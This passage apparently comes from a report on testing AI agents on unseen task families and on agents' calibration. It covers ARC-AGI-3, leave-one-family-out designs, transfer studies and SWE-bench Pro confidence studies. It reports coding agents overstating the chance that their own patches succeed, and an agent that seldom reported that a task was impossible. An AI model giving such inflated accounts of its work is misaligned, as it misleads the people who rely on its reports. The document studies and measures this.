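A new bug report in a familiar repository is a new instance of a known task family in a known environment. If the developer tuned the agent on other bugs in the same repository, the agent may already have instructions about where the code is and how to run the tests.

SWE-bench Pro's held-out set contains bugs from unfamiliar repositories. The environment is new, but the agent does the same job of reading an issue, editing code and submitting a patch. Kapoor and colleagues class resolving a GitHub issue as a single task, so new repositories are a suitable test for a claim about resolving issues. A claim about software engineering in general would require holding out other jobs, such as moving a database to a new system or finding the cause of an outage.

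"Resolving issues" is arguably too broad to be one family, because two bugs in the same project may need entirely different reasoning. An evaluator could instead define families by type of fault. Either way, the evaluator should draw the boundaries before seeing any results. Otherwise they could draw them so that the agent appears to succeed across many families.

Renaming is an easier case. Replacing Acme with another customer, or rewording the request, leaves the structure, tools and method unchanged. Rai tested how rewording affected a trained tool selector. The selector found every tool the agent would need 100% of the time on practice tasks in their original wording, and 96.4% of the time when a different model had reworded the same tasks. The drop is a useful measure of sensitivity to wording, but neither figure shows how the selector would do on a different job.

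The ARC Prize Foundation has a more formal way to catch disguised copies. Its designers write a separate program to solve each of two games, then look for a single program that solves both. If the joint program is at least 50% shorter than the two separate programs combined, the games are probably too similar.

Two games with 100-line solutions would count as distinct unless a joint program for both took 100 lines or fewer, no longer than either solution alone. If the solutions shared 80 lines, the joint program would need about 120 lines, only 40% shorter than the combined 200, so the games would count as distinct. The test therefore removes near-copies but lets through games that have a great deal in common.

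### A new game in ARC-AGI-3

An ARC-AGI-3 game shows the agent a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, with no stated rules or goal. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and it has to discover what these actions do. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and in later ones the agent has to combine what it has learned. The designers avoid letters, numbers and cultural symbols, and they keep a game only if at least two of ten people complete it on first sight.

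The Foundation scores each level by dividing the number of actions a good human player took by the number the agent took, then squaring the result. If the human needed 10 actions and the agent took 100, the agent gets (10/100)^2, or 1%. This heavily penalises trying moves at random.

There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing models that run on their developers' servers, and 55 fully private games for the competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them.

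Each private game can reasonably count as an unseen family, because its rules and goal are different and a method for one game may be useless in the next. But all 135 games use the same grid and a small set of actions, and all require the player to discover the goal. A developer could therefore train a model on thousands of imitation games to make it good at exploring this sort of puzzle. The private score supports a general claim about grid games with hidden rules, but it is weaker evidence that an agent can learn, say, an unfamiliar accounting system.

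A gap between public and private scores is also harder to interpret when the hidden games differ from the public ones. The earlier ARC-AGI-2 has public and hidden sets of similar difficulty. The solver in Land's *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) scored 76.11% on the public set and 72.9% on the semi-private one, so it probably hadn't overfitted much. On ARC-AGI-3, Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the hidden ones. That gap could come from overfitting or from the hidden games being harder.

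Models have improved quickly on this benchmark. At launch in March 2026, the best score on the semi-private games was about 0.5%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with a scaffold that let it carry notes forward, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra in December.

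The scaffold made a large difference, but it didn't have STeP's problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes similar changes for GPT-5.6 Sol, which kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. Both settings would help with many long tasks, and neither contains anything about a particular game. The September result is therefore strong evidence that a model can learn unseen games as efficiently as people do. It is less certain that the genre was also new to the developer, because the public games had been available for months and outsiders can't inspect the training data.

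### When a plain agent also succeeds

Success on an unseen family does not show that experience with other families helped. In *CORTEX*, Keerthana and Gupta (2026) describe a system that stores checked records of completed tasks so that it can reuse the procedures. In a small pilot, they gave it four practice cases with two kinds of rule, thresholds (such as a minimum age) and combinations of conditions. They then tested it on four cases with two other kinds, exceptions that override a general rule and choices made in a fixed order.

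The system solved all four cases, as did a version without the stored experience and a plain agent that called the model once. The rule types were new to the system's memory, but the model could already handle them. The measured transfer, which is the score with experience of other families minus the score without it, was therefore zero. Four cases are also very few, since an agent with a 50% success rate would solve all four one time in sixteen.

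### Leave-one-family-out testing

Keerthana and Gupta's main experiment used a more thorough design, known as leave-one-family-out testing. It works like this:

1. The evaluator sorts every task into a family before seeing any results.
2. The evaluator sets one family aside and removes all trace of it from the training data, the agent's memory and the examples in its prompt.
3. The developer trains, tunes and selects the system using only the remaining families.
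4. The evaluator freezes the system and runs it on the family that was set aside.
5. The evaluator runs a baseline on the same tasks, identical except that it has no experience of the other families.
6. They start again from scratch with the next family, until each has had its turn.
7. The evaluator reports the score and the difference from the baseline for every family, along with the averages.

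Reporting the score for each family is important because an average of 70% across ten families could mean 70% on every family, or 100% on seven and 0% on three. Someone with a new kind of task would have very different prospects in these two cases.

Keerthana and Gupta tested a system on 1,000 synthetic cases from eight families of rules, five from clinical guidelines and three from health-coverage policy. Each family in turn served as the new one, and the system gave the expected answer in every case. But a fixed program applied the rules, and it received the new family's rules already written in a form it could run. In the first of these tests, a baseline with no stored experience also got 100 out of 100. Across all eight, the system did more work per case with stored experience than without it (52.75 units compared with 40.50). Keerthana and Gupta accept that future tests need to distinguish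 between a procedure that carries over to new families and a program that runs rules someone has already written for it.

This kind of test controls only the steps that the developer repeats in each round. Developers don't retrain the large language model from scratch each time, so its pretraining data may include every family. The scaffold's author has usually seen all the families too. The result is therefore evidence only about families that are new to the later training, the memory or the prompt. The same limit applies when researchers use the method on probes of a model's internal states.

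### Families set the sample size

Tasks from the same family tend to succeed or fail together. An agent that misunderstands how the billing tool works will probably get most invoice tasks wrong, so the twentieth invoice task adds little information beyond the first few. The within-family correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. When ρ is 0, two results from the same family are no more alike than two from different families, and when it is 1, the agent passes every task in a family or none.

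With n tasks in equal families of m tasks each, the loss of information is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

equivalent number of independent tasks = n / design effect

If a test set has 200 tasks in 10 families of 20, and results within a family have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 200 tasks then give about as much information as 200 / 6.7, or about 30, independent tasks. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the standard error (the typical random error in its score) is about 9 points. It would be √(0.25/200), or 3.5 points, if all 200 tasks were independent. The correlation widens the 95% interval from about 7 points either side of the score to about 18.

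| Tasks | Families | Design effect | Equivalent independent tasks | Standard error at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 6.7 | 30 | 9.2 points |
| 2,000 | 10 | 60.7 | 33 | 8.7 points |
| 200 | 40 | 2.2 | 91 | 5.2 points |
| 200 | 200 | 1.0 | 200 | 3.5 points |

If a test set has 200 tasks from ten families, using ten times as many tasks from those families barely helps, but spreading the 200 tasks over 40 families makes them three times as useful.

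This calculation assumes that the evaluator wants to generalise beyond the ten families in the test. If a company will use the agent only for those ten families, it doesn't need to allow for chance in the choice of families, and the ordinary standard error is more accurate.

Rai's study shows the effect in real data. Its sealed test had 119 tasks from 21 templates, which Rai treats as families. To estimate the uncertainty in each result, Rai recalculated it 10,000 times, each time on tasks drawn at random from the test with repeats allowed. Six of the 12 planned comparisons were statistically significant. When Rai drew whole families instead, two of those six were no longer significant.

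One comparison that held up was between an agent that writes a short script to call its tools and one that calls them one at a time. For the Qwen model, the interval around the scripting agent's advantage nearly doubled in width when Rai sampled whole task families instead of individual tasks. Only about 31 independent tasks would give an interval that wide.

Rai ran another 119 tasks from the same 21 families to see whether adding a tool selector to the script-writing agent helped. If the tasks had been independent, doubling their number would have narrowed the intervals by about 29%. The intervals narrowed by only 10% for Qwen and 8% for Gemma, and widened slightly for the third model, Nemotron.

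The practice tasks came from the same 21 families as the sealed ones, so the study measures performance on new tasks from familiar families. Rai states that the study does not test unseen task families, and lists this, along with the simulated tools and the lack of reworded requests, as its largest limitation for anyone applying the results elsewhere. Including a few families absent from the practice tasks would have been more informative on that point than the second batch of 119 tasks.

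## How well agents transfer to unseen task families

An agent that passes tests on 21 kinds of office task, like those in Rai's study, may soon receive a twenty-second kind. Transfer is how well an agent does on such unseen families. The argument for testing it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Deployed agents meet tasks from outside the families in the test.
2. Success within a family can depend on regularities that other families lack, such as fixed tool names or a fixed order of steps.
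3. A score within a family therefore doesn't settle how the agent will do on other families.

The conclusion leaves open whether the agent will do well or badly on new families. Some agents do very well.

### Do the premises hold?

The first premise is false for some deployments, such as an agent that only processes one company's invoices. If the work never changes, this objection succeeds. But narrow work often changes, for example when a supplier renames a tool or a service starts returning a different error message. The task family is still the same, but a pattern the agent relied on may be gone.

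Another objection is that few tasks are really new to a model trained on much of the internet and many practice environments. Outsiders can't check this directly because they can't inspect the training. A company's internal tools and private records are probably new to the model, but they may work much like public ones. If the objection is right, agents should do well on tests of unfamiliar work, but finding out requires running those tests.

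An experiment by Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) supports the second premise. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 6,050 synthetic tasks that involved looking up places and doing calculations with tools. The model became nearly perfect on further tasks of the same kind. The researchers then changed the conditions:

- A familiar tool kept its name, but its description now forbade the agent to use it. Accuracy fell by 50.4 points.
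- A tool replied that it was obsolete and named a replacement. Accuracy fell by 45.3 points.
- The documentation reversed the order in which the agent had to use two tools. Accuracy fell by 28.0 points.
- A necessary tool failed for good and had no substitute. The agent should have reported that the task was impossible, but it did so only 0.2% of the time.

These figures come from a model trained to imitate clean, successful examples. When the researchers disturbed some of the training examples, without copying the disturbances used in the test, the three losses shrank to between 4.1 and 9.8 points, and the agent recognised the impossible tasks 99.6% of the time. Breaking the regularities in the training data therefore removed most of the damage, which is good evidence that the original model had depended on them. A version trained by trial and error did better on most of the changes but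 also failed badly when the order of the tools was reversed. The experiment shows that the problem can occur, but it used one small model on artificial tasks, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is among current agents.

### Training on one environment and testing on others

People use "transfer" to mean either an agent's score on a new task family, which a buyer wants to know, or whether training on another family changed that score, which a developer may want to know. Most training studies measure the change. An agent can score well on a new family without training having made a difference, as in Keerthana and Gupta's pilot, where a plain agent also succeeded.

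Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, studied reinforcement fine-tuning. In this method, a model attempts a task several times, the environment scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. They used two versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and five text environments:

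- WebShop is a simulated online shop.
- SearchQA asks questions that the agent answers with a search engine.
- TextCraft is about crafting items as in the game Minecraft.
- ALFWorld has household tasks, such as finding and moving objects.
- BabyAI is a simple world laid out on a grid.

The researchers trained each model on one environment at a time and tested it on all five. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, first for the 3B model and then for the 7B model. Bold marks the environment used in training.

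| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+72.6 / +57.9** | +2.2 / +2.1 | +4.0 / +7.1 | +9.9 / −2.4 | +9.1 / +12.2 | +6.3 / +4.7 |
| SearchQA | +7.7 / +18.5 | **+18.1 / +14.9** | +8.3 / +1.6 | −1.1 / −9.8 | +3.9 / +13.3 | +4.7 / +5.9 |
| TextCraft | −0.8 / +9.7 | −1.5 / +1.0 | **+59.4 / +47.3** | −2.2 / +4.9 | +1.9 / +11.0 | −0.7 / +6.7 |
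| ALFWorld | +6.6 / +5.7 | −0.2 / −1.6 | +10.4 / +2.5 | **+78.6 / +65.4** | +2.9 / +5.9 | +4.9 / +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +13.1 / −18.3 | −1.0 / −1.8 | +2.3 / +5.6 | −8.7 / +1.6 | **+24.7 / +21.8** | +1.4 / −3.2 |

Training on ALFWorld raised the 3B model's score there by 78.6 points, to 91.8%, but raised its scores on other environments by only 4.9 points on average. It still scored below 25% on WebShop, SearchQA and TextCraft. Averaged across all five training environments, the 3B model gained 50.7 points on the environment it trained on and 3.3 points on the others. The 7B model gained 41.5 and 3.4 points respectively. Of the 40 scores on environments a model hadn't trained on, 12 fell.

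The 7B model transferred much better to harder tasks in the same environment. Training it only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. A hidden test set of harder shopping tasks would have made this agent look very adaptable.

Some of the transfer from SearchQA to WebShop has a plausible explanation. Before training, the model tended to paste a shopper's whole request into WebShop's search box. Practice on SearchQA taught it to search for key details and pick out the relevant results, which also helps in WebShop. Transfer to ALFWorld may be harder because ALFWorld answers every invalid action with "Nothing happens.", which gives an agent little help in correcting bad habits.

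The results for BabyAI are harder to explain. The 7B model's WebShop score fell from 28.6% to 10.3% after training on BabyAI. Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list of valid actions that BabyAI provides at every step. But the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score by 13.1 points, so the list can't be the whole explanation.

Developers can reduce the problem by training on the new environment too. After further training on TextCraft, the WebShop-trained 7B model reached 82.5% there and kept almost all of its WebShop score. This is useful if the developer knows where the agent will work, but the environment is then no longer unseen, so the result isn't evidence of transfer.

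### Which training environments help most?

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found that realism was a poor guide to choosing training tasks when developers don't know where an agent will work. The study used an 8B Llama model and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck).

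They measured two properties of each environment. "State information richness" is the number of characters of text the agent has to process at each step. "Planning complexity" is the average number of steps in an attempt, with failed attempts counted as 50 steps. The last column below is the average change in score on the other three environments after training, for a starting model that had already seen examples from three of the four environments.

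| Trained on | Characters per step | Steps per attempt | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 points |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 points |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 points |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 points |

Training in any of the environments lowered the average score in the others, so "better transfer" here means a smaller drop. SciWorld and Sokoban caused the smallest drops. Both present a lot of text and require long plans, whereas WebShop needs less planning and ALFWorld presents less text. The model scored higher on SciWorld after training on Sokoban (13.0%) than after training on ALFWorld (10.0%), even though ALFWorld's household tasks resemble SciWorld's laboratory tasks far more than Sokoban's abstract box puzzles do.

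Four environments are too few to establish a rule. Neither property alone puts them in the right order, and it is easy to fit an explanation to four cases using two properties. The researchers call this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive" and tested part of the explanation directly. They added irrelevant text to what the agent saw during training, such as a remark that the wall was blue, without changing the tasks. After WebShop training with this extra text, the model scored 25.8% on ALFWorld, compared with 17.0% without it and 21.9% before any of this training. Adding such text to ALFWorld and Sokoban training also raised the total score on the other environments, but by much less.

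Because the added text carried no useful information, the agent may have learned to ignore distractions. The experiment therefore doesn't quite show that rich environments teach more. Lv and colleagues also got better results by disturbing the training data, and both experiments suggest that some transfer failures come from training data that is too tidy.

### Training on many environments

More varied training has produced larger gains. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) starts with a mathematical problem that a program can solve, such as how much stock to order. A language model then turns the problem into a simulated business with at least ten tools. The agent doesn't see the numbers behind the simulation and has to use the tools to find what it needs. The researchers made 3,300 of these environments and trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on three families of problem.

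Their score compares the agent's result with two references:

score = (agent's result − default result) / (best possible result − default result)

A fixed default plan scores 0, and the best plan that someone with full information could make scores 1. If the default earns $100, the best plan earns $300 and the agent earns $220, the score is (220 − 100) / (300 − 100) = 0.6. Scores below 0 count as 0. The agent may be unable to score 1, because it begins without full information.

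| Families tested | Average gain |
|---|---|
| New instances of the three training families | +0.56 |
| Near: other optimisation problems | +0.63 |
| Far: two groups with different decisions or limits on gathering information | +0.24 and +0.16 |

Gains depend on the starting score, so the larger gain on near families doesn't mean that the agent scored higher there than on the families it trained on. On one set of families, the untrained model started at 0.449 for stock control and 0.117 for another problem, so it could gain at most 0.551 on the first and 0.883 on the second.

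Another comparison suggests why this training transferred. The untrained model scored 0.962 on five kinds of problem when they were written out in full. When it had to act on the same problems step by step, it scored 0.231 even with all the numbers revealed, and 0.204 when it had to find them. In one seven-period task, it spent 27 of its 29 units of budget in the first three periods. Training raised the three scores to 0.992, 0.875 and 0.815. The model could already do the mathematics, so it mostly learned to gather information and plan ahead, which is useful in many task families.

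The agent also improved on outside benchmarks. Its trip-planning score rose from 0.700 to 0.794, and its score on a selected set of tool-use tests rose from 61.25 to 64.08. In a simulated year of running online shops, its average final balance rose from 54,294 to 182,844. However, the shop averages come from only five runs before training and five after, and one of the runs before training ended in bankruptcy. Several of the same researchers also built the shop benchmark. The eleven families are also less varied than one might expect from their number, because the same process generated them all.

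*CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on a narrower kind of transfer, using pairs of services that had each appeared in training but never together. The training tasks connected several services, for example by using a flight's arrival time to choose a restaurant booking.

| Model size | Gain on familiar pairs | Gain on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | +6.7 points | +5.3 points |
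| 4B | +30.0 points | +24.0 points |
| 8B | +28.0 points | +16.0 points |

The models kept 57% to 80% of their gain when the pair was new. This is encouraging for a company that wants to connect tools the agent already knows, but it is weaker evidence about tools the agent has never used. Yu and colleagues state that they haven't shown reliable performance on entirely new services. Their 8B model improved on outside benchmarks, from 1.7% to 10.8% on a shopping-planning test and from 14.4% to 23.6% on a general assistant test, but it still failed most of the tasks.

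Mercor, a company that sells expert-made training data, has reported transfer to professional work. Robinson (2026), in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, describes what happened after Mercor trained the open model GLM-4.7 on agent tasks in law, consulting and corporate finance. The model's score rose on three other benchmarks:

- from 26.5% to 34.6% on Toolathalon, which tests work across 32 software applications
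- from 52.5% to 58.2% on APEX, which tests professional reasoning without tools
- from 55.0% to 62.7% on GDPval, which compares the model's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations

In the APEX result, medicine was among the fields that improved most, even though the training contained no medical tasks, while finance, which the training did cover, slipped slightly. On one medical task, both versions of the model found the right kinds of test to order, but only the trained version kept the clinical details in its answer. Robinson argues that the model had learned better working habits, such as checking intermediate results. Scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning stayed flat, which fits that explanation.

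Mercor, the vendor, reported this result itself and benefits if customers believe that its data has wide effects. The GDPval figure comes from a single run. APEX is Mercor's own benchmark and shares several professions with the training tasks, so Toolathalon and the medical part of APEX are better tests of transfer than the overall APEX score.

### Frontier agents on unfamiliar work

Most of these experiments used small models. The strongest current models have much broader training and often handle new settings without special preparation. *General Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested five agent designs with five models on six benchmarks, covering software engineering, customer service, research and personal assistance. The agents could work in every domain without being adapted to it. Changing the design moved a model's results by up to 12 points, but the choice of model mattered more. The two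 open models' scores dropped sharply with particular designs or on particular benchmarks, while the three closed models' scores did not.

This supports the objection that broad training leaves few task families unseen, at least for common kinds of work. But developers have strong reasons to train models on software and customer service, so success in these domains is weak evidence of how well agents do in less common ones.

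*Running the Gauntlet* (Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces GauntletBench, which tests agents on web applications that agent benchmarks rarely cover. It has 20 tasks in each of five applications: a video editor, a workflow builder, a 3D modeller, a flight analyser and a circuit designer. In June 2026, the best agent succeeded on 19.1% of the tasks. People without expertise in these applications succeeded on more than 80%.

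The gap was large, but unfamiliarity may not be the main cause. The tasks rely heavily on vision, and the researchers chose them to test three abilities that other benchmarks neglect: following events over time, understanding graphics, and reasoning in three dimensions. An agent that can't judge depth would fail in a familiar 3D program too. An evaluator could separate the two causes by testing the same abilities in applications the agent knows well. The 19.1% figure predates the latest models, so it may understate what agents can do now.

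Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no stated rules or goal, show how quickly results on unseen tasks can go out of date. The record was below 1% at the launch in March and had reached 30.2% by July 24, when ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Opus 5 translating puzzles into algebra and writing its own equations for reflections. By November, three companies had models above 97%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, which also lists scores for the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

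| Model | Date listed (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 October | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | 57.5% | 0.4% |

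The top three scores add to the evidence that leading agents can learn unfamiliar games, and the lower scores support the case for testing transfer. Inkling 2 Small solved four-fifths of the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 but scored almost nothing on the interactive games. Someone who knew only the first result could easily have expected a much higher score on the games. The games' scoring exaggerates the gap, though, because it penalises extra actions heavily.

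The scaffold also affects these scores. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra achieved its 100% with an adapter from its provider. In an earlier example from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game once its scaffold let it keep its earlier reasoning. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its own agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100%, but on the public games, which developers can study. An agent that can learn an unseen family may therefore still score low because it forgot what it had learned a few minutes earlier.

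It is less clear how far success in the games carries over to other work. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the games test novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, which real tasks also involve. But using a video editor also requires reading a crowded screen and following moving images. Running GauntletBench on the models that now master ARC-AGI-3 would be a good test of how much these extra requirements matter.

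### Why the results differ

How much the families differ explains part of the variation. In *LatentGym*, Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model on sequences of ten related games. In one game, the agent repeatedly guesses a number between 1 and 1,000, but the answer is always one of a few recurring numbers, so an agent that notices this can stop searching the whole range. The researchers trained one version on four games and others on three of the four, testing each of these on the one left out. Including a game in the training raised the total score on it by about 4.5 points on average, while training only on the other three raised it by about 0.6, roughly an eighth as much.

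Whether a new task family needs a skill taught in training is a better guide to transfer than how similar the tasks look. Shopping and question-answering tasks look different but require similar searching. Household and laboratory tasks look alike, yet training on one did little to improve performance on the other.

Differences in the models' starting scores may explain why two of the studies conflict. Training on ALFWorld raised WebShop scores by 6.6 and 5.7 points in the experiments of Xi and colleagues, but lowered them by 7.8 and 19.2 points in those of Liu and colleagues. Both teams used the same two environments, so the distance between environments can't easily account for the difference. But Liu and colleagues began with models already trained on WebShop, which scored 34.4% and 38.3% there, compared with 15.3% and 28.6% for the models in the other study. Their models therefore had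 more WebShop skill to lose. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the two teams also used different base models and training settings.

A strong baseline can also help transfer. The model in Shen and colleagues' experiment could already solve the written problems almost perfectly, so training only had to teach it to use that knowledge while acting. A model that didn't know the mathematics would have had far more to learn, and most of that might have been specific to one task family.

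Broader training generally helps, but covering some task families can make performance on others more fragile. Mittal and colleagues found that a model trained on several games scored 19% higher on average than models trained only on the tested game. In the Meta study, early practice on three environments protected those skills during later training on something else. Sokoban wasn't among the three. After WebShop training, the Sokoban score fell from 14.1% to 9.0% for the model with the early practice but stayed at about 12.5% for the model without it.

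Among the small models, size explains little of the difference in transfer. The 3B and 7B models of Xi and colleagues had almost identical average gains outside their training tasks, and the 8B CrossEnv model lost a larger share of its gain on new pairs than the 1.7B model did. Leading models far outperform small ones on ARC-AGI-3, but they probably also have broader training, stronger reasoning and better scaffolds. Companies rarely publish enough about their training for outsiders to tell which of these factors accounts for the gap.

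## What calibration results show

A company rarely has hidden tests for its own work, but it can ask the agent to estimate how likely it is to have succeeded. If these estimates were reliable, people could review the doubtful work and accept the rest, even on kinds of task that no benchmark covers. Calibration studies check how reliable they are by comparing them with known outcomes. The estimate is usually a stated percentage, but researchers can also compute one from the probabilities the model assigns to the words it writes, or from its internal activations.

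### Measuring confidence

An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it succeeds. For example, it should complete 80% of the tasks on which it states 80%. Suppose an agent states 90% on five tasks and completes three of them, and states 50% on another five and completes two.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the tasks into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and success in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups:

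ECE = sum over groups of (share of tasks in group) × |success rate − average confidence|

For the ten tasks, this is 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.5| = 0.20, so the agent's confidence is off by 20 percentage points on average. Researchers often use ten equal confidence bands. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that changing the bands can change which method ranks best.

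The Brier score is calculated without grouping the estimates. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. The three successes at 90% contribute 0.01 each, the two failures at 90% contribute 0.81 each, and the five tasks at 50% contribute 0.25 each, which gives a score of (0.03 + 1.62 + 1.25) / 10 = 0.29. An agent that stated 50% for every task would score 0.25 whatever the results, so this agent's estimates are worse than uninformative ones.

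AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks successes above failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The five successes and five failures make 25 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 9 pairs, and the 12 ties count as 6, so AUROC is (9 + 6) / 25 = 0.60. Random ranking would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would score 1. Only the order matters, so halving every stated confidence would leave AUROC unchanged.

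### Calibration and capability vary independently

An agent that completes 35 of 100 tasks and states 35% confidence on each one is perfectly calibrated. Because its confidence never varies, nobody can use it to tell which 35 tasks succeeded. The table compares this agent (agent A) with three other invented agents that each attempt 100 tasks.

| Agent | Completed | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
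|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 35% on every task | 0 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| B | 35 | 95% on 20 tasks (19 completed), 20% on 80 tasks (16 completed) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| C | 35 | 99% and 80% on the same two groups as B | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| D | 90 | 60% on every task | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Agent B is far more useful than Agent A, because a customer can accept 20 of B's 100 results with almost no checking and review the other 80. Agent C ranks its results as well as B does, but anyone who took its confidence estimates at face value would trust many failed results. Agent D is by far the most capable but is badly calibrated.

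D also has a better Brier score than A, although only A is calibrated. The Brier score combines calibration, the ability to separate easy cases from hard ones, and a term that depends only on the overall success rate. This makes it a poor way to compare the calibration of agents with different success rates.

Calibration and performance also vary independently in real models. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of question answering, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on its low setting were almost equally accurate (74.5% and 74.9%), but their calibration errors were 0.141 and 0.078. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents scientific tasks that required them to find and run a specialist model. Claude Sonnet 5 predicted its own scores more accurately than the open model Qwen3.5-397B but scored lower.

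Calibration can also improve without an improvement in discrimination. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on the customer-service tasks of τ-bench, but not on GAIA, whose assistant tasks involve web browsing and files. On GAIA, some of the newest models had worse discrimination than older ones.

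### Asking a coding agent about its own work

The most detailed study of coding agents' confidence is by Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They gave 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks to agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and the benchmark's hidden tests decided which attempts succeeded. A separate agent running the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read and search the code but could not run or change anything. The researchers collected estimates at several points:

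- before the work, from the task description and the repository alone
- during the work, after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps
- after the work, from the finished patch
- after the work again, with an instruction to look for bugs before giving a number.

Each cell below gives the average estimate, followed by the AUROC.

| Model | Tasks solved | Before | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
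| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70%, 0.62 | 73%, 0.58 | 61%, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99%, 0.53 | 77%, 0.51 | 62%, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64%, 0.64 | 61%, 0.55 | 47%, 0.64 |

Every average prediction is far above the actual success rate. After reviewing its patches, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success on average but achieved 35%. Its Brier score was 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. Its AUROC was 0.58, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.70, so its confidence may have been no better than chance at ranking successful patches above failed ones.

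All three models ranked tasks by chance of success slightly better before the work than after seeing the finished patch, although 100 tasks are too few to establish the difference. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task, which added a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the model estimated a 45% chance of success before the work and gave finding the exact name of a setting as the main difficulty. After seeing a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

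Agents' confidence usually fell as they worked, but by about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, and it fell slightly more on the tasks the model went on to solve. Its calibration error improved from 0.31 to 0.21, but its AUROC worsened from 0.62 to 0.52. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

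Rating each step separately would not easily solve this problem, because the chance of completing the whole task also depends on how the steps' outcomes are related. Lin and colleagues describe a two-step task in which each step has a 50% chance of success and the agent correctly states 50% for both. Multiplying these estimates gives 25% for the whole task, but the true chance is 50% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and zero if one fails whenever the other succeeds.

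Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its confidence estimates and more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by about the same amount on good and bad patches (0.11 and 0.12), so the instruction didn't help tell them apart. For the other two models, confidence fell more on the bad patches. For example, one patch for Open Library added a missing identifier to a list of fields, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another function would still leave the identifier out and gave the patch 25%, and the patch did fail. Such cases suggest a real benefit, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant for either of the two models that improved.

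Polling several models would not have fixed the overconfidence. For 87% of tasks, all three models agreed before work began on whether an attempt would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases.

### Rescaling, and the labels it needs

There is a cheap cure for the inflated numbers. Platt scaling fits a curve that converts each confidence score into a new probability:

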